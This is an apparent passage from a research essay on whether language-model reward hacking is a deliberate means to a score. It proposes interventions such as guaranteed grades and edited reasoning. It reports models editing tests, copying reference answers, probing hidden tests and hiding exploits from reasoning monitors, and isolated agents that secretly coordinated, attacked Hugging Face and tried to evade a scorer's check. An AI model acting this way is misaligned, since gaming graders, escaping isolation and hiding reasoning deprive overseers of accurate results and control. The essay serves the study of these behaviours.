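Such a test could use a coding policy that often edits test files. Each version of the prompt would contain the same request, the same code and the same failing tests, and would allow the policy to hand in the code unchanged. Only a statement about the grader would differ. With h as the rate of test editing, the main measure would be

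Δ_assured = logit h(the tests decide the score) − logit h(full marks already recorded)

We would expect a positive value if the editing is a means to the score, but other explanations are possible. "Full marks" may suggest to the policy that the job is finished, so a further version should state that the grader has already recorded a score of zero, which will stand whatever the policy hands in. Editing can't affect the score in either version.

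| What drives the editing | The tests decide the score | Full marks already recorded | Zero already recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score | Edits | Stops | Stops |
| A habit that failing tests set off | Edits | Edits | Edits |
| Showing the user a passing test run | Edits | Edits | Edits |
| Any unfinished job | Edits | Stops | Edits |

The habit and the attempt to impress the user produce the same results here. Telling the policy that the user will never see the test run could separate them. A control equivalent to the apple would also be sensible, such as a statement that the grader has already recorded the task's arrival time. This sounds similar to the other statements but leaves the score undecided, so it shouldn't reduce the editing.

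Getting the policy to believe the guarantee is harder, because graders don't normally award marks before seeing any work, and a capable model may take the statement for a trap. Training the policy on synthetic documents could help. These might describe a small group of tasks, marked with an ordinary-looking code, for which the grader always records full marks in advance to test its own software. The later prompt would then need to include only the code.

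The developers could make these documents true by adding such tasks to training. If every answer earns the same score, R̂ − R̄ is always zero, so on average these tasks don't push the policy toward or away from editing. The policy would have to combine what it had learned about the code with whatever reason it has for editing, much as the rats had to combine what they had learned separately about the lever and the pellets.

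The guarantee also must not change anything else about the task. A model that learns its work won't count may infer that nobody wants the work, and stop editing tests for that reason. Experimenters could check for this by measuring habits that have never affected the score, such as how the policy names its variables. If those change too, the guarantee has probably changed more than the policy's expected score.

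Continued editing doesn't prove that the editing is a reflex. The policy may not believe the guarantee, may have another reason to edit, or may need so little effort to edit that it has no reason to stop. Experimenters can look for a weaker sign of the same dependence by varying task difficulty. If p is the chance that honest work passes, honest work has an expected value of 10p − 1 to the agent in the original example. Editing has an expected value of 7.5, which is higher only when p is below 0.85, so an agent that edits for the score should stop editing on easy tasks. But a simple rule such as "edit after three failed attempts" would produce a similar pattern, so this test can only supplement the main one.

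### What a stated plan shows

When a model writes that it will fool its grader and then does so, the plan may not be the reason it cheated. The blog post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025) argues that older systems usually found their exploits by accident, whereas recent ones often reason about how they are evaluated and then cheat on purpose. In one of its examples, o3 had to write a faster version of a program. Its code copied the answer from the reference solution, and a comment in the code called this a "cheating route".

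The comment suggests that the model distinguished the shortcut from the intended solution, but it doesn't show that the model would have dropped the shortcut if a high score had been guaranteed without it. The plan could also be a learned justification, like those Khursheed and colleagues found before harmful answers.

Experimenters can test whether a plan affects the model's behavior by changing the plan. They could stop the model after it writes that editing the tests will satisfy the grader, replace that sentence with "The grader has already given full marks," and let the model continue. If it edits the tests anyway, the stated reason probably wasn't necessary. The model may be more likely to treat this guarantee as true in its own reasoning than in a user's message, though it might still detect that the sentence doesn't fit.

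Two studies from 2025 show why the absence of a plan in a model's written reasoning is hard to interpret. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that had to repair code to pass all its tests. The model often described its exploits in its reasoning, and a monitor that read this reasoning could catch many of them. When the researchers penalized such reasoning in training, the model stopped writing about exploits but used them almost as often. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that models could learn to use exploits that they rarely mentioned in their reasoning.

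The blog post suggests that the exploits in the Anthropic study may have been so simple that the models could use them without writing anything down. This seems plausible, and it would mean that a stated plan is better evidence when the exploit is complicated. A model that has to keep track of ten steps probably relies on its notes. But it could need the notes to carry out the steps even if the reason it gives there has no effect on whether it uses the exploit.

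A stated plan is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for an exploit to be a means to the score. Its value as evidence depends on the model's training. If nobody has rewarded or penalized the model's written reasoning, a stated plan to fool the grader is fairly good evidence that the exploit is a means to the score, and the absence of one is at least some evidence that the model has no such plan. After training like that in the OpenAI study, the absence of a stated plan is very little evidence, since the model may be aware of its grader without saying so.

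### Trying, failing and learning about the scorer

Behavior over many steps can be harder to explain as a reflex than a single exploit is. METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It counted both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallowed as cheating. The model probed for information about hidden tests and also extracted hidden source code that described an expected answer.

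METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR doesn't consider either figure a robust measurement. The difference shows how much the exploits could raise a score, but not that the model used them for that reason. The goblin habit also raised scores. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats.

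The model's attempts to get information are more revealing, because learning what is in a hidden test raises the score only if the model uses it later. But a reward at the end of a task can reinforce every earlier step, including the search. If many training tasks had hidden tests, a policy could have learned a fixed routine of looking for the tests and fitting its answer to them.

Ward and colleagues' definition suggests a way to check. In one of their examples, a robot acquires coffee beans in order to make coffee, and could skip that step if it already had the beans. An experimenter could give the coding policy the contents of the hidden tests at the start. The policy should then stop probing if it was doing so to learn about the tests, but continue if the probing is a fixed routine. This is much easier than guaranteeing a score because developers routinely show models their tests. If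 the policy stopped, that would show that the probing is a means to information, but the experimenter would still have to test whether the information is a means to the score.

A larger example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a piece of software using one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible for about 30–40% of the targets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

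Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct string for any of their tasks. But after reading a paper about the benchmark, they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They spent the next few days looking for ways around that check. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched the check on, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they already had.

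The agents were in effect guaranteed to pass but didn't know it. Their behavior depended on the scorer they believed in, as we would expect if they chose the exploit as a means to a score. Days of work on an imaginary check are hard to explain as a habit of handing in whatever looks correct. The agents were evidently acting on specific beliefs about this evaluator, even though those beliefs were wrong.

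But their own scores can't be the whole explanation. Many agents thought they had already ruined their chances, because the scorer would see that they had come across the string in a forbidden way. Other agents argued that these agents should join risky experiments, since they had nothing left to lose. Some agents took such risks and ended their own runs early while gathering information for the group. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), a personal account by one of the investigators, describes agents that were eager to help their peers even when this did nothing for their own task.

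An agent that believes it has already failed cannot expect to raise its own score, as in the version of the experiment where the grader has recorded a zero. If it cared only about that score, it would have no reason to continue. Yet it would be odd to call its work on fooling the scorer incidental. Perhaps it was trying to raise the other agents' scores. The criterion therefore has to specify whose score the exploit is meant to raise.

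There are other explanations. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. METR didn't investigate how the behavior arose in training. The blog post on deliberate hacking also suggests that reinforcement learning can make models more persistent, more creative and more willing to try approaches that are unlikely to work when they have no better option. An agent with these traits might search for a way around any obstacle, whether a bug in its code or a scorer that flags suspicious work.

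A reader of Cotra's account proposed a similar explanation, that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. This is a real alternative for ordinary tasks but less convincing for the impossible ones. Many agents were confident that they couldn't do what the instructions asked and looked for ways to make the scorer accept an answer anyway. If that counts as completing the task, then completing the task is hardly different from getting a high score.

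The agents worried that the scorer would read the record of their actions, but made no apparent effort to disguise their written reasoning, which would have been visible in the same record. This does look like something carried over from training. METR suggests that they may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train on it. Or they may have picked up this belief from the benchmark paper or general knowledge about scorers. A policy may well pursue a score flexibly in some respects and follow habits in others.

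The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze more than a thousand long transcripts. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they worried that its summaries exaggerated how coordinated and impressive the agents were. Quotations from the agents' reasoning support the broad findings about the check, but it would be unwise to draw strong conclusions about any one agent's motives.

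### Is there more to an aim than successful prediction?

All of this assumes that there is a fact about why a policy exploits a flaw. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a system has beliefs and aims if we can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent that has them, and that there is no further fact about what it believes or wants. He called this way of predicting behavior the *intentional stance*. A person playing against a chess computer can anticipate its moves by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing how the program works. Dennett would say that this makes it true that the computer wants to win.

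Carroll and colleagues come close to this view when they define intent by how we can understand a system. This view would also make the fourth criterion much easier to apply, because a policy would count as wanting a high score if assuming that it does reliably predicted its exploits. Nobody would have to look for anything else inside it.

More than one description can predict the same behavior. One policy might edit tests to get a high score, and another might edit them whenever a test fails. Like the two-weight policies from the three-answer example, these two could behave identically throughout training and behave differently only when an experimenter guarantees a high score. At most one of the two descriptions was right about each policy, even when both made the same predictions.

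Dennett's defenders can accept this, because the intentional stance is also supposed to predict what a system would do in new situations. A description that fails once the score is guaranteed was therefore never fully successful. They can add that a rule such as "edit when a test fails" could be given exceptions to fit each new result, but still wouldn't predict the next one. This is a good reply, but it means that we can't attribute an aim to a policy just because the aim predicts its ordinary behavior. We have to predict what the policy would do under interventions, and then carry out those interventions.

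Even then, behavior may not show whether the exploit was chosen as a means to a high score. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioral test agrees with their definition of intention, which is based on the agent's own beliefs and utilities, if the agent chooses the best policy under every intervention and changes its policy only when the change makes it strictly better off. Outside those conditions, almost any system that changes its behavior can pass the test for having intentions. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to meeting the conditions for the test to be useful, but say it is unclear how far language models fit the assumption of robustly optimal behavior. The refusal to translate the instructions for the explosive is a good reason for caution, since one extra sentence changed the model's behavior and two very different accounts of its intentions fit the change.
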